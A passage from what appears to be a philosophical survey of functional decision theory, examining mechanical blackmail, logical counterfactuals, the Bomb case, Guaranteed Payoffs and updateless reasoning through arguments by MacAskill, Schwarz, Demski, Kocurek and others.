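with the observation back in the condition. Taken literally, it excludes every case in which box B is empty. FDT would then agree with CDT on taking both boxes, and for the same reason it would pay in mechanical blackmail. FDT's distinctive verdicts therefore require the simpler expression in equation (4).

Updating on the letter first and changing the output afterwards makes the choice unstable in an FDT graph, because the letter is downstream of the output. For CDT the order made no difference, because the act does not affect the letter. A target sure that it will pay learns nothing from the letter about whether the threatener would have mistaken a refuser for a payer. If it then supposes that it refuses, the letter almost certainly disappears, so refusing looks better. A target sure that it will refuse learns from the letter that the threatener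 has made this mistake. With the mistake held fixed, paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000, so paying looks better. Whichever choice the target expects to make, it prefers the other, like the man deciding whether to leave Damascus. Equation (4) avoids the problem by never conditioning on the letter.

### Keeping or forgetting the observation

*Operationalizing FDT* treats this as a choice about how to define the *do* operator. In a physical graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the agent's future, so an agent without an oracle cannot have observed any of it and has nothing to forget. In a logical graph, an agent can already have observed something downstream of its choice. For example, the hitchhiker who has reached the city knows that the driver gave them a lift, which depended on whether their procedure pays.

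There is also a choice about the arrows that lead into the output. CDT's operator cuts the arrows into the act, so that setting the act gives no information about its causes. One could do the same to the output or leave its incoming arrows in place. The two choices give four rules, which can be compared on the hitchhiker problem:

| | Keep observed facts downstream of the output | Forget observed facts downstream of the output |
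|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | The hitchhiker does not pay | The hitchhiker pays |
| Leave the incoming arrows | The hitchhiker does not pay (this rule is EDT) | The hitchhiker pays |

Suppose being rescued is worth 1,000 units of utility and paying reduces utility by 1. A hitchhiker who takes into account already being in the city compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for not paying, and does not pay. One who forgets being in the city compares 999 for paying with 0 for not paying, and pays. In mechanical blackmail, the target pays if it takes into account having received the letter and refuses if it forgets this. Cutting the incoming arrows makes no difference in either problem.

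Forgetting only downstream facts is a smaller step than ignoring all observations. In counterfactual mugging, how the coin lands doesn't depend on whether the agent would pay, so an agent that forgets only downstream facts still knows that the coin landed tails and keeps its $5. An agent following equation (4) pays, because it doesn't condition on tails. The full proposal in *Operationalizing FDT* would also have the agent pay, since a separate rule, adopted because of a problem about anthropic probabilities, forbids updating on any observation. If the coin is replaced with a digit of pi that the agent has calculated, the agent doesn't pay unless one also adds a commitment to be logically updateless.

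### When one logical fact causes another

The target needs a graph whose arrows point the right way to know what to forget. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has one. Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

*Operationalizing FDT* proposes to define logical causation by conditional independence, the relation that holds when one fact screens off another. For example, suppose some threateners are more hopeful than others and so more inclined to forecast payment. A threatener's hopefulness is independent of the target's output. But once we know that she forecast payment, learning that she is hopeful makes it less likely that the target would pay. This pattern indicates a collider, with arrows running into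 the forecast from both her hopefulness and the target's output. If the arrow ran from the forecast to the output instead, her hopefulness would be evidence that the target would pay even before we knew the forecast.

This method works only while the agent is uncertain about the output and the forecast. Once it is sure of them, both have probability 1, and nothing it learns can change that. The agent therefore has to return to an earlier state of uncertainty. It might do this with a logical inductor, which is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent would go back to a step at which the output was still uncertain.

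Another suggestion, which does not require ignorance, counts two statements as dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined, since the proofs then share some structure. A commenter objected that this measure detects only positive dependence, because having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove.

Even complete knowledge of the independences may not determine the direction of an arrow. If B screens off A from C, the arrows might run from A through B to C, or from B to both A and C. According to the post, real graphs contain many variables, some of which will probably determine the direction, as the threatener's hopefulness does in the example. For practical purposes, the post recommends drawing the graph by intuition, checking it against the independences and revising it until it fits them. A complete theory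 would have to work without the intuitive first draft.

Logical XOR blackmail shows why one might also want to cut the incoming arrows. Early in life, before hearing of updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does not logically cause the agent to survive. According to the post, an agent that forgets downstream facts will burn the money unless it also cuts the incoming arrows.

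The verdict on the agent that leaves the arrows seems to hold only if the agent remembers what it has proved. But the proved statement, that exactly one of the two things happens, depends partly on whether the agent burns the money. If the graph represented this statement as a collider with arrows from both, the agent would forget it and keep its $10.

The post leaves the right response open. One could burn the money because doing so is good news, or keep it because burning it would not prevent death. The agent might also keep it because it would have wanted to commit to doing so before finding the proof. Finally, one could deny that the case is possible. In ordinary XOR blackmail, an honest predictor's letter establishes the connection between the action and the outcome, but an agent that never updates on observations could not learn of the connection from the letter. It is hard to see how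 pure calculation would establish such a connection unless burning the money affected survival.

### Functional and updateless are separate ingredients

FDT changes both what the agent chooses and what it does with its observations. MacDermott and colleagues separate these changes using graphs that pair every variable with a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, or policy.

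Their classification has two dimensions. A theory is evidential if it conditions on the choice, causal if it intervenes on the choice in a physical graph, and functional if it intervenes in a logical graph. It is also either updateful or updateless, which gives six theories.

One test case is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a twin with the same source code. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They choose in separate rooms, so neither choice affects the other.

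| Theory | How it evaluates a choice | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical graph and conditions on the observation | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical graph and conditions on the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
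| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the policy in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the policy in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the three updateful theories take both boxes and the three updateless theories take one. Mechanical blackmail has the same structure, so the updateful theories pay and the updateless theories refuse. Updateful FDT, which MacDermott and colleagues believe nobody had described before, pays even though it uses logical counterfactuals.

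To refuse, a target that evaluates policies must also stop conditioning on the letter. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that picks a policy while still conditioning on its observations will usually behave just as if it had picked an act.

The choice of graph matters in the twin case. An updateless CDT agent defects because its policy does not cause the twin's policy, while an FDT agent treats both policies as results of the same computation. For threats, this difference appears in Barnett's case of the independently written program. It also appears in XOR blackmail, where MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful EDT to pay and updateful FDT to refuse because paying would not logically affect the termites.

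A target can reach FDT's verdict on mechanical blackmail without using logical counterfactuals. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT in general, since the two seem to differ only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each policy, which one could estimate by watching similar agents. An FDT agent needs to know what would follow if its procedure had a different output, and nobody can yet say how it could find this out.

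### What else would be different?

Schwarz's main technical complaint concerns this gap. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it. For example, they assume that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction, accepting whatever follows along the way. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If a procedure in fact outputs "pay", this reasoning implies that if it had output "refuse", the threatener would both have sent a letter and not have sent one.

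Limiting what follows from the supposition creates another difficulty. While the target supposes that its procedure refuses, it presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the procedure pays. Schwarz argues that the target's degrees of belief would then violate the laws of probability, under which anything entailed by a certainty must also be certain.

He also asks how far the change would spread. Suppose the same procedure handles both blackmail and ordinary bills. When the target supposes that it refuses to pay the blackmailer, it may also have to suppose that it doesn't pay its electricity bill. FDT might then recommend giving in to blackmail because of the benefits of paying for electricity.

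Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though each conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that FDT agents need only counterpossibles about how predictors would respond to a different output, which people seem able to judge. But being unsure whether a conjecture is true is easier than supposing something one knows to be false, which a target must do to consider refusing once it has worked out that its procedure pays.

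Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse causal theorists of relying on impossible suppositions. They compare imagining a different act while holding the decision function fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist need not hold the function fixed, and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) quotes this reply with approval in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. When we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, we can imagine that its decision function outputs "take one box".

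Schwarz wonders why an FDT agent doesn't similarly suppose only that it is the kind of agent who refuses. Kocurek develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. It relies on an ambiguity also found in "the winning lottery number might have been even". If the winning number is 7, this sentence is true if it means that another number could have won, but false if it means that 7 could have been even. Similarly, "my decision procedure might have refused" is true if it means that I could have had a different procedure.

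Kocurek argues that this possible version suits most people, who don't know exactly what procedure they follow. The impossible version arises only for an agent certain that it uses a particular function and that it would still use that function whatever the output. A program that can read its own source code might be such an agent.

The possible version handles mechanical blackmail well, because if the target had been the sort of agent who refuses, a threatener who studied it would have forecast a refusal. But this is an ordinary causal claim about the target's make-up, which an updateless CDT agent could accept. This version also seems to lose what is special about FDT, because if the target had used a different procedure, a twin with independently written code would presumably have kept the old one.

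Kocurek also thinks that agents who do need counterpossibles can use them. On one approach, supposing that a function has a different output means reinterpreting the words that describe it, as when we reason about what would follow if "seven" meant eight. He answers the worry about probability by distinguishing the agent's use of "not" and "and" from the theorist's. The agent's beliefs can obey the laws of probability in the theorist's language even while the agent supposes a contradiction in its own. Kocurek admits that this account is incomplete, since it doesn't settle which reinterpretations are reasonable.

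Bentham's Bulldog presses the objection in cases where the two functions are similar but not identical. Few predictors run an exact copy of the agent. Suppose the threatener's program differs from the target's but has always given the same output. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether her program's output would also be different if, impossibly, the target's were. On this view, FDT therefore has no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

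The obvious repair is to use ordinary probabilities and ask what the agent would expect if it learned that its procedure refuses. According to Bentham's Bulldog, this turns FDT into updateless EDT. For example, if a predictor only checks for a gene correlated with taking two boxes, learning that one's procedure takes one box is evidence that one lacks the gene. The repaired theory would therefore recommend taking one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend taking two.

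One could instead count only correlations with other algorithms, since a gene is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks people for a harmless lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Not smoking would be evidence that the algorithm had not damaged one's health, so the repaired theory would forbid smoking, again contrary to FDT's intended verdict.

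The repair causes few problems in mechanical blackmail, where updateless EDT also refuses to pay. The objection matters most to someone who wants to distinguish predictors from lesions, and making that distinction was one of the main reasons for introducing FDT.

### Which systems compute the same function?

FDT also needs an account of when two physical systems run the same procedure. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not, so it shows −4 for 2 + 2. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the calculator is computing the negative of each sum, but if the sign marks positive numbers there, it is doing ordinary addition in a different notation. MacAskill concludes that the two calculators are just physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we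 interpret their displays.

If we allow any interpretation that matches inputs to outputs, unrelated systems may count as running the target's procedure. MacAskill suggests that some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure. If the target then supposed that it refused to pay a blackmailer, it would also have to suppose that the economy was different, and it might decide whether to pay based on growth figures.

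FDT can give strange recommendations even when it is undisputed that two people share a decision procedure. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have children, which they know would make them miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, they probably would not exist, and they would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. CDT recommends having none, because their decision has no effect on their father's, and a follower of CDT in their position would have a much better life.

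An updateless defender can answer that followers of FDT are more likely to be born, just as refusers are less likely to be threatened. But here the benefit comes from someone else's choice, so Procreation is a problem even for someone who thinks an agent should consider all the effects of its disposition.

### Pragmatic FDT

An academic decision theorist sympathetic to FDT has proposed a version, called pragmatic FDT, that does without a general theory of algorithms or logical counterfactuals. It counts a correspondence between the agent's procedure and something in the world only if the agent can spell it out, test it and benefit from it. The agent decides in four steps:

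1. It works out what CDT recommends and the expected utility of doing that.
2. It searches for parts of the world that probably compute the same function as its own decision procedure, allowing for different labels on the inputs and outputs.
3. For each correspondence, it finds the policy with the highest expected utility. With the probability that the correspondence is real, it assumes that the other system changes along with its policy. With the remaining probability, it assumes that the world behaves as CDT would expect.
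4. It adopts the best policy that beats the CDT baseline. If there is none, it follows CDT.

The foreign calculator is no longer a problem, because we can match its answers to ours by adding or removing a minus sign. It doesn't matter whether we say the two calculators run the same algorithm. Nobody has found a usable correspondence between a person's decisions and the US economy, so the agent ignores the possibility of one.

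The agent uses familiar methods to find correspondences. Two machines running identical code are an easy case, as long as neither malfunctions. Different programs for the same task can also match, and the agent can test this by running them on many inputs and looking for one where their outputs differ. If a predictor claims a good record, the agent can ask for randomised trials to find out whether the predictor models decisions or only relies on something correlated with them, such as a gene.

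This also answers MacAskill's worry that FDT's verdict would change abruptly as a predictor became more sophisticated. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor judges people only by nationality, because such a predictor isn't modelling anyone's procedure, and takes one box if the predictor runs a faithful simulation. Under the proposal, the verdict still changes abruptly, but it does so when the agent can find a correspondence worth exploiting.

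In mechanical blackmail, suppose the threatener either has a faithful model of the target's decision procedure or makes the threat whatever the target would do, and let p be the target's probability that the model is faithful. The threshold for indiscriminate threateners then applies to 1 − p, so the target refuses only if p is above 99.9%. In counterfactual blackmail, a p just above one third is enough for the target to refuse. Few real targets could be 99.9% sure that a stranger has a faithful model of them, and a target with 24 hours to respond can hardly run trials on the threatener to find out.

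Pragmatic FDT replaces logical counterfactuals with testable correspondences, but its four steps do not settle whether the target should update on the letter. If the target intends to refuse, the letter shows that the threatener had no faithful model of it. If the target updates on this, p falls to zero and the target should pay. If it does not update, p keeps its earlier value, and the target should refuse whenever that value is above the threshold.

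## Whether certainty about the observed threat settles the choice

In mechanical blackmail, a target that has read the letter knows that paying will cost it $1,000 and refusing will cost it $1,000,000. FDT and the updateless rule still require it to refuse. Many philosophers think that a theory with this consequence must contain a mistake, however good the reasoning behind it looks.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

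In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) turns this reaction into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would bring them should choose the act that brings the most. MacAskill notes that this choice doesn't require expected utility theory, and he thinks every plausible decision theory has to respect the principle.

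His test case is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes it will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to decide what to put in Left. She put a bomb there if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise kept the box empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

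Followers of CDT and EDT take Right. A follower of FDT takes Left. To see why, suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million. A policy of taking Left on seeing the bomb loses

10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000,

which is less than a trillionth of a cent. A policy of taking Right loses almost exactly $100. Taking Left remains the better policy unless the agent considers burning worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars, and an agent with values like that could hardly cross a road to collect $100.

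Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's critique, noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it will take Left, so the predictor will nearly always leave the box empty. An agent who sees a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. Taking Right costs $100 in that case and nothing in any other, so an updateless agent takes Right too. The theories disagree only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

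### The premise that a defender has to deny

On that reading, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent knows that taking Left means burning to death and that taking Right means losing $100.
2. Burning to death is worse for the agent than losing $100.
3. If an agent knows what each of its acts would bring, the rational act is the one that brings the most utility.
4. So the rational act is to take Right.
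5. FDT recommends taking Left.
6. So FDT is wrong about which act is rational.

One might deny the first premise because a careful reasoner never gives an empirical claim a probability of 1. MacAskill answers that anything in one's evidence has probability 1, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty anyway. Ordinary doubts about the note make no difference, because if burning is as bad as losing $10 million, taking Right costs less in expectation as long as the agent gives the bomb a probability above one in 100,000. An agent who takes seriously the possibility that it might be the predictor's simulation has a different kind of doubt, and Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't cover that agent.

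Denying the fifth premise doesn't help much either. Critics who think logical counterfactuals are indeterminate may say that FDT recommends nothing, but updateless EDT doesn't use such counterfactuals and also recommends Left. The second premise is beyond dispute, which leaves only the third, Guaranteed Payoffs, to reject.

Guaranteed Payoffs is awkward to deny because it assumes so little. It doesn't favour causal over evidential reasoning, since followers of CDT and EDT both obey it. It doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem with an opaque box or to XOR blackmail, because the agent doesn't know what its acts would bring. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes another threat to which it doesn't apply. Once a year, a predictor forecasts whether a homeowner would pay her $1,000 on receiving a letter from her. She infests the house with termites unless she forecasts payment, and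 in either case she then sends the letter, which explains what she has done. A follower of EDT pays, and a follower of CDT doesn't. Guaranteed Payoffs favours neither theory here, because the homeowner hasn't yet found out whether there are termites.

A causal theorist who wants to condemn that payment needs a stronger principle, such as never choosing an act that does worse than an alternative whatever the facts outside one's influence turn out to be. Someone who rejects the stronger principle can still accept Guaranteed Payoffs, which is enough on its own to require payment in mechanical blackmail.

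### A dollar and a leg

Schwarz makes the same complaint with a smaller demand. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet, for a single payment of $1, about an indiscretion that would ruin the target if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people respond, but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could find itself in this position. The target is rationally certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He argues that it is irrelevant that refusers are seldom blackmailed, because the target can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

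Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. His case also requires a remarkably accurate blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if she mistakes fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. If she is less accurate, FDT recommends handing over the dollar.

The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT dislikes examples in which one loss dwarfs the other, because fear tempts readers to take the safe option. Something like this may be happening in Bomb. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. Guaranteed Payoffs also requires payment there, but refusing to pay two thirds of what one stands to lose doesn't sound insane. Part of the horror of taking Left must therefore come from the size of the loss.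 The principle applies however large the loss is, so someone who rejects it when the difference is $50 million has no obvious reason to accept it when a life is at stake.

Bentham's Bulldog, writing in 2026, tries to separate the act from its benefit by putting decades between them. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates one of the sleepers to forecast whether, thirty years after waking, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. Her forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and she wakes him only if she expects him to do it. Let W be the value of waking and L the cost of losing the leg. The policy of cutting is worth

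0.999 × (W − L),

and the policy of not cutting is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy if waking is worth even slightly more than the leg. FDT therefore recommends cutting, although by then the man has been awake for thirty years and runs no risk of never having woken.

This case is easier for the defender than Bomb. Out of 1,000 sleepers who would cut and 1,000 who would not, the predictor wakes 999 of the first group and one of the second. Almost everyone who reaches the thirtieth year is there because they were going to cut, and they have already received the benefit they are giving up the leg for. Someone who takes Left in Bomb or pays in counterfactual mugging has received no benefit.

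The man with the leg is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city, except that he made no promise and has no rescuer to thank. Readers who would pay the driver but keep the leg are probably moved by the promise or by gratitude rather than by the merits of the policy.

### Acts and dispositions

Neither critic denies that an agent benefits from being disposed to refuse. In another of Schwarz's examples, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. If he would rather expose them both than pay, and she knows this, she leaves him alone. Schwarz says philosophers have long recognised that an agent in such cases would be better off irrational. On this view, acting on the disposition to refuse is still a mistake once the demand has come.

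MacAskill generalizes this distinction. A theory can assess characters, rules and ways of deciding as well as acts, and the standard for success need not be the best guide to achieving it. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but plays better by following rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything at once, so that the best disposition is the one with the best effects, and the best act is chosen the same way. A target should then become someone who refuses, but if a threat arrives anyway, the rational act is to pay. He thinks this captures what is attractive about FDT. He sees no paradox in a rational disposition producing an irrational act, because the disposition and the act are different things.

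But the threatener forecasts the act, so a disposition to refuse protects the target only if it would lead to a refusal. Suppose a target accepts MacAskill's view and reconsiders after the letter arrives. It concludes that paying is rational, and if it does what it considers rational, it pays, so it never had the disposition to refuse. To have that disposition, the target must either stop deliberating or refuse despite concluding that paying is rational.

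In related comments on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski says he thinks the best way of deciding should follow the best policy, which should consist of the best acts. Distinguishing these levels carefully makes this demand clearer but doesn't refute it. He adds that CDT and EDT both fail to meet it, because their followers would often choose FDT for later problems, while followers of FDT would keep FDT.

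MacAskill doubts that FDT would win such a contest. He argues that the best theory to adopt depends on the world. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to adopt any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill replies that a parent who already knew what was in the boxes, but whose daughter did not, would hope she followed CDT. He adds that nobody can carry out any of these theories' calculations from moment to moment, so the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules.

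These replies weaken the claim that FDT is the best theory to adopt, but they don't remove the tension in the view that one should be disposed to do what one shouldn't do. A causal theorist can accept that tension, as people do with other useful dispositions that occasionally lead them to act wrongly, but must also accept that fully reflective followers of CDT will be blackmailed.

Schwarz proposes avoiding this by changing what the agent wants. If Donald is proud enough to prefer that he and Stormy both suffer rather than give in, refusing is rational by CDT's standards, and she has the same reason to leave him alone. In mechanical blackmail, the target would have to value defiance at more than $999,000, and Guaranteed Payoffs would then require refusing. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, it would follow CDT and care what happens to others.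 It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

A proud agent can deter blackmail without violating Guaranteed Payoffs. But the payoffs in mechanical blackmail already include any pleasure the target takes in defiance, so the proud agent faces a different problem from the one in dispute, which is what a target without that pride should do.

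### The gambler who has lost

Demski compares the objection from Bomb to a complaint about gambling. Suppose someone accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour, and loses. It would be silly to call the bet irrational because everyone now knows the outcome. By stipulation, agents in Bomb who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. The rare agent who does find one loses under a policy that saves all the others $100.

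The comparison shows that the policy was good, but not that taking Left is rational now, because a gambler who has lost usually has no decision left to make, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right. A closer parallel would be a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, whose bookmaker has died without heirs, and whom nobody will ever ask about the debt. Whether it is rational for that gambler to pay is as disputed as whether it is rational to take Left.

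Demski himself judges acts by the updateless standard. MacAskill objects that relying on the prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose someone thought they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found they preferred hummus. MacAskill says that, judged by the prior, they should order avocado. Demski answers that a policy can make the order depend on what the person discovers. Even according to the prior, "order whichever you turn out to prefer" has a higher expected utility than "order avocado", so by the updateless standard the person should order hummus.

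The updateless and updateful standards give the same answer here because what the customer would order has no bearing on which sandwich they turn out to like. Demski is therefore right that his standard is coherent and that it agrees with common sense about sandwiches. But the two standards give different answers in Bomb and in mechanical blackmail, and someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will say that in such cases the agent should use the one that reflects what it knows.

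Game theorists define the two standards using a tree of a game's possible moves. An optimal strategy has the highest expected payoff from the root of the tree. Subgame optimality is stricter and requires the strategy to also be best from every later point, including points that the strategy itself makes unlikely. Demski describes updateless decision theory as the result of dropping subgame optimality in single-player games. Guaranteed Payoffs applies subgame optimality at points where the player knows every remaining payoff. In these terms, the disagreement no longer depends on logical counterfactuals, but neither standard provides a reason to prefer it to the other.

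### Fair problems

A defender may also reply that Bomb, like mechanical blackmail, is a fair problem, because the agent's losses depend on what it would do and not on which theory it follows. Two other examples are not fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Schwarz asks what would happen if someone set out to punish followers of FDT by offering them only bad options, which makes the treatment depend on the theory itself. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone who would take one, which makes the payoff depend on behaviour in a different problem.

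In a fair problem, the outcome is supposed to depend only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Schwarz objects that "depend" is ambiguous. If it means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best. If it means something closer to influence, a follower of CDT will deny that even Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He allows that, on a special reading, followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but only because that reading was made to fit FDT. MacAskill likewise thinks that calling FDT superior in the classic cases begs the question, because causal and evidential theorists each believe that their own choice has the higher expected utility.

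Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares should have given a setting in which "fair" has a rigorous definition, and he offers single-player game trees as one. Such a tree records which acts lead to which payoffs and cannot include a rule that punishes agents for the decision theory they use, so every problem it can represent is fair. The best policy is then well defined, but it is best as judged from the root of the tree, and critics refuse to apply that standard to an agent further along.

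The appeal to fairness answers the complaint that the predictor in Bomb is persecuting a certain kind of agent, but MacAskill's argument doesn't rely on that complaint. A player in a perfectly fair game can reach a point where one move loses $100 and another loses a life, and the game's fairness alone doesn't show that the player should accept the larger loss.

### Bomb as ransomware

The proponent of pragmatic FDT argued in 2026 that Bomb looks bizarre mainly because the predictor has no motive. The argument starts from the note, which can't report what the predictor's simulation showed if she writes it before running the simulation. For the note to be informative, she has to forecast what the agent would do if it found one. If the agent would take Right, she leaves both the note and the bomb, and if it would take Left, she leaves neither. Her forecast is about a situation that may never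 happen, like the blackmailer's forecast of how the target would respond to a letter.

Suppose we add just one detail to the case, that the predictor loses something when an agent takes Left despite the bomb. She then has a reason to spare anyone who would do that, and she behaves like a criminal who attacks companies with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.

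| | Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's move | She puts a bomb in Left | She encrypts the company's data |
| How the target finds out | The predictor's note | The ransom demand |
| Giving in | Take Right and lose $100 | Pay $100 and recover the data |
| Refusing | Take Left and burn | Lose the data |
| Why the opponent spares refusers | The story gives no reason | A failed attack wastes her effort and attracts the police |

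A company that never pays ransoms will escape nearly every attack by a criminal who can foresee this, but will occasionally lose its data when she misjudges it. On this account, an agent who takes Left is in the position of that company after a misjudged attack. Players in games often accept a loss in one branch for gains in others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. Responders turn down lopsided offers even though they lose money by doing so, and proposers learn to make fairer ones. It follows, on this account, that critics are judging the choice within one branch, while defenders are judging the policy across all of them. The word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right, and the dispute is the old one over whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial.

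The ransomware comparison is a good one and makes FDT's verdict on Bomb seem much less strange. But the added detail is about the predictor's payoffs and doesn't change the agent's. By Guaranteed Payoffs, the agent should take Right and the company should pay. Anyone who already thought the company should pay has no reason to change their mind about Bomb.

The new story may also bring in reasons that Bomb was designed to exclude. Real companies expect to be attacked again, and other criminals may hear whether they paid. Responders in the ultimatum game may simply enjoy punishing greed. To match Bomb, the company must be the last one on earth, suffer only one attack, and take no satisfaction in defying the criminal. Under those conditions, refusing to pay looks much more like taking Left.

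FDT gives the same advice to agents who have made a commitment, such as a company that has announced a policy of never paying, and to agents who haven't, such as someone who walks up to the boxes with no plan. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines whether a rational agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan that conflicts with its present preferences. Some of the arguments she surveys focus on the rationality of not reconsidering a plan. Others hold that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act that the agent disprefers. Arguments about not reconsidering can help only an agent that made a plan and hasn't reopened it, and an agent reading the predictor's note and wondering what to do is already reconsidering, if it ever had a plan. Arguments about ways of deliberating apply more widely, but like the gambler comparison,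 they have to explain why the merits of the procedure carry over to an act whose results are already known.

How binding the commitment is also matters. If the company has locked its bank account, it can't pay, so there is no choice for Guaranteed Payoffs to apply to. If the company has only resolved not to pay, it still can, and the principle requires it to break its resolution. Defenders of FDT are concerned with the second case. They hold that an agent should refuse to pay even when it has the money and nothing stops it from paying.

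### Where the problem begins

Another objection is that the defender has changed the question. In mechanical blackmail as originally posed, the target decides what to do after the letter has arrived. The branches in which no letter came are already ruled out, so refusing cannot protect them. A target that refuses for the sake of those branches is solving a different problem, one that starts before the letter arrives.

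Demski agrees that updateless reasoning changes the problem as MacAskill states it, but insists that the change is legitimate. In his view, a decision problem should always specify some way of predictably getting agents into the situation, which he calls the construction, and agents should be judged by how they handle the construction as a whole. In Bomb, the construction is the predictor's procedure, with its error rate of one in a trillion trillion. If MacAskill had said only that Left would burn the agent and Right would cost $100, a follower of FDT would take Right. Followers of CDT and EDT face the same choice whether or not the description includes the predictor.

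FDT can therefore require different choices from two agents who face identical boxes and have the same knowledge of what is inside. It requires an agent to burn if a predictor placed the bomb, but to pay $100 if the bomb fell into the box by accident. Schwarz holds that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. He would compare theories by their results across a wide range of problems, whatever the origin of those problems, though he concedes that he can't prove this test is better. Every defence of refusal considered so far, including the ransomware comparison, depends on rejecting his claim that origins are generally irrelevant.

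Demski's demand makes sense for someone comparing rules or designing agents. That person has to know how often agents meet a situation to work out how much they will lose by following a rule. It is less clear why the demand should bind the agent itself, which has to choose whether or not anyone can explain how people usually come to face the choice. Constructions can also begin at different points, and one that starts with people who have just received blackmail letters would favour paying. Demski could reply that it leaves out how the letters came to be sent, but then he has to say how far back a construction should reach, which is the updateless rule's problem of choosing a prior.

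The objection can't rest on how late the decision problem begins. Newcomb's problem also begins late, after the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, and that alone doesn't persuade evidentialists to take both boxes. The objection has to rest on the target having seen everything relevant, which makes it another appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs.

### Choosing a payoff known to be lower

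Carlsmith is between the two camps. He finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive and sees why people wonder how an agent that knowingly takes less could be rational. Yet he would happily pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. He worries that promises and gratitude may be influencing him, so he suggests a harsher version in which the rescuer is a mean AI system without consciousness. It demands that the hitchhiker burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine.

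Carlsmith says that in the desert he would be willing to strap to his arm a bomb that would go off if he failed to pay. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he would rather do without such devices. Bombs aren't always available, but making and keeping commitments is a skill that people can practise and use anywhere.

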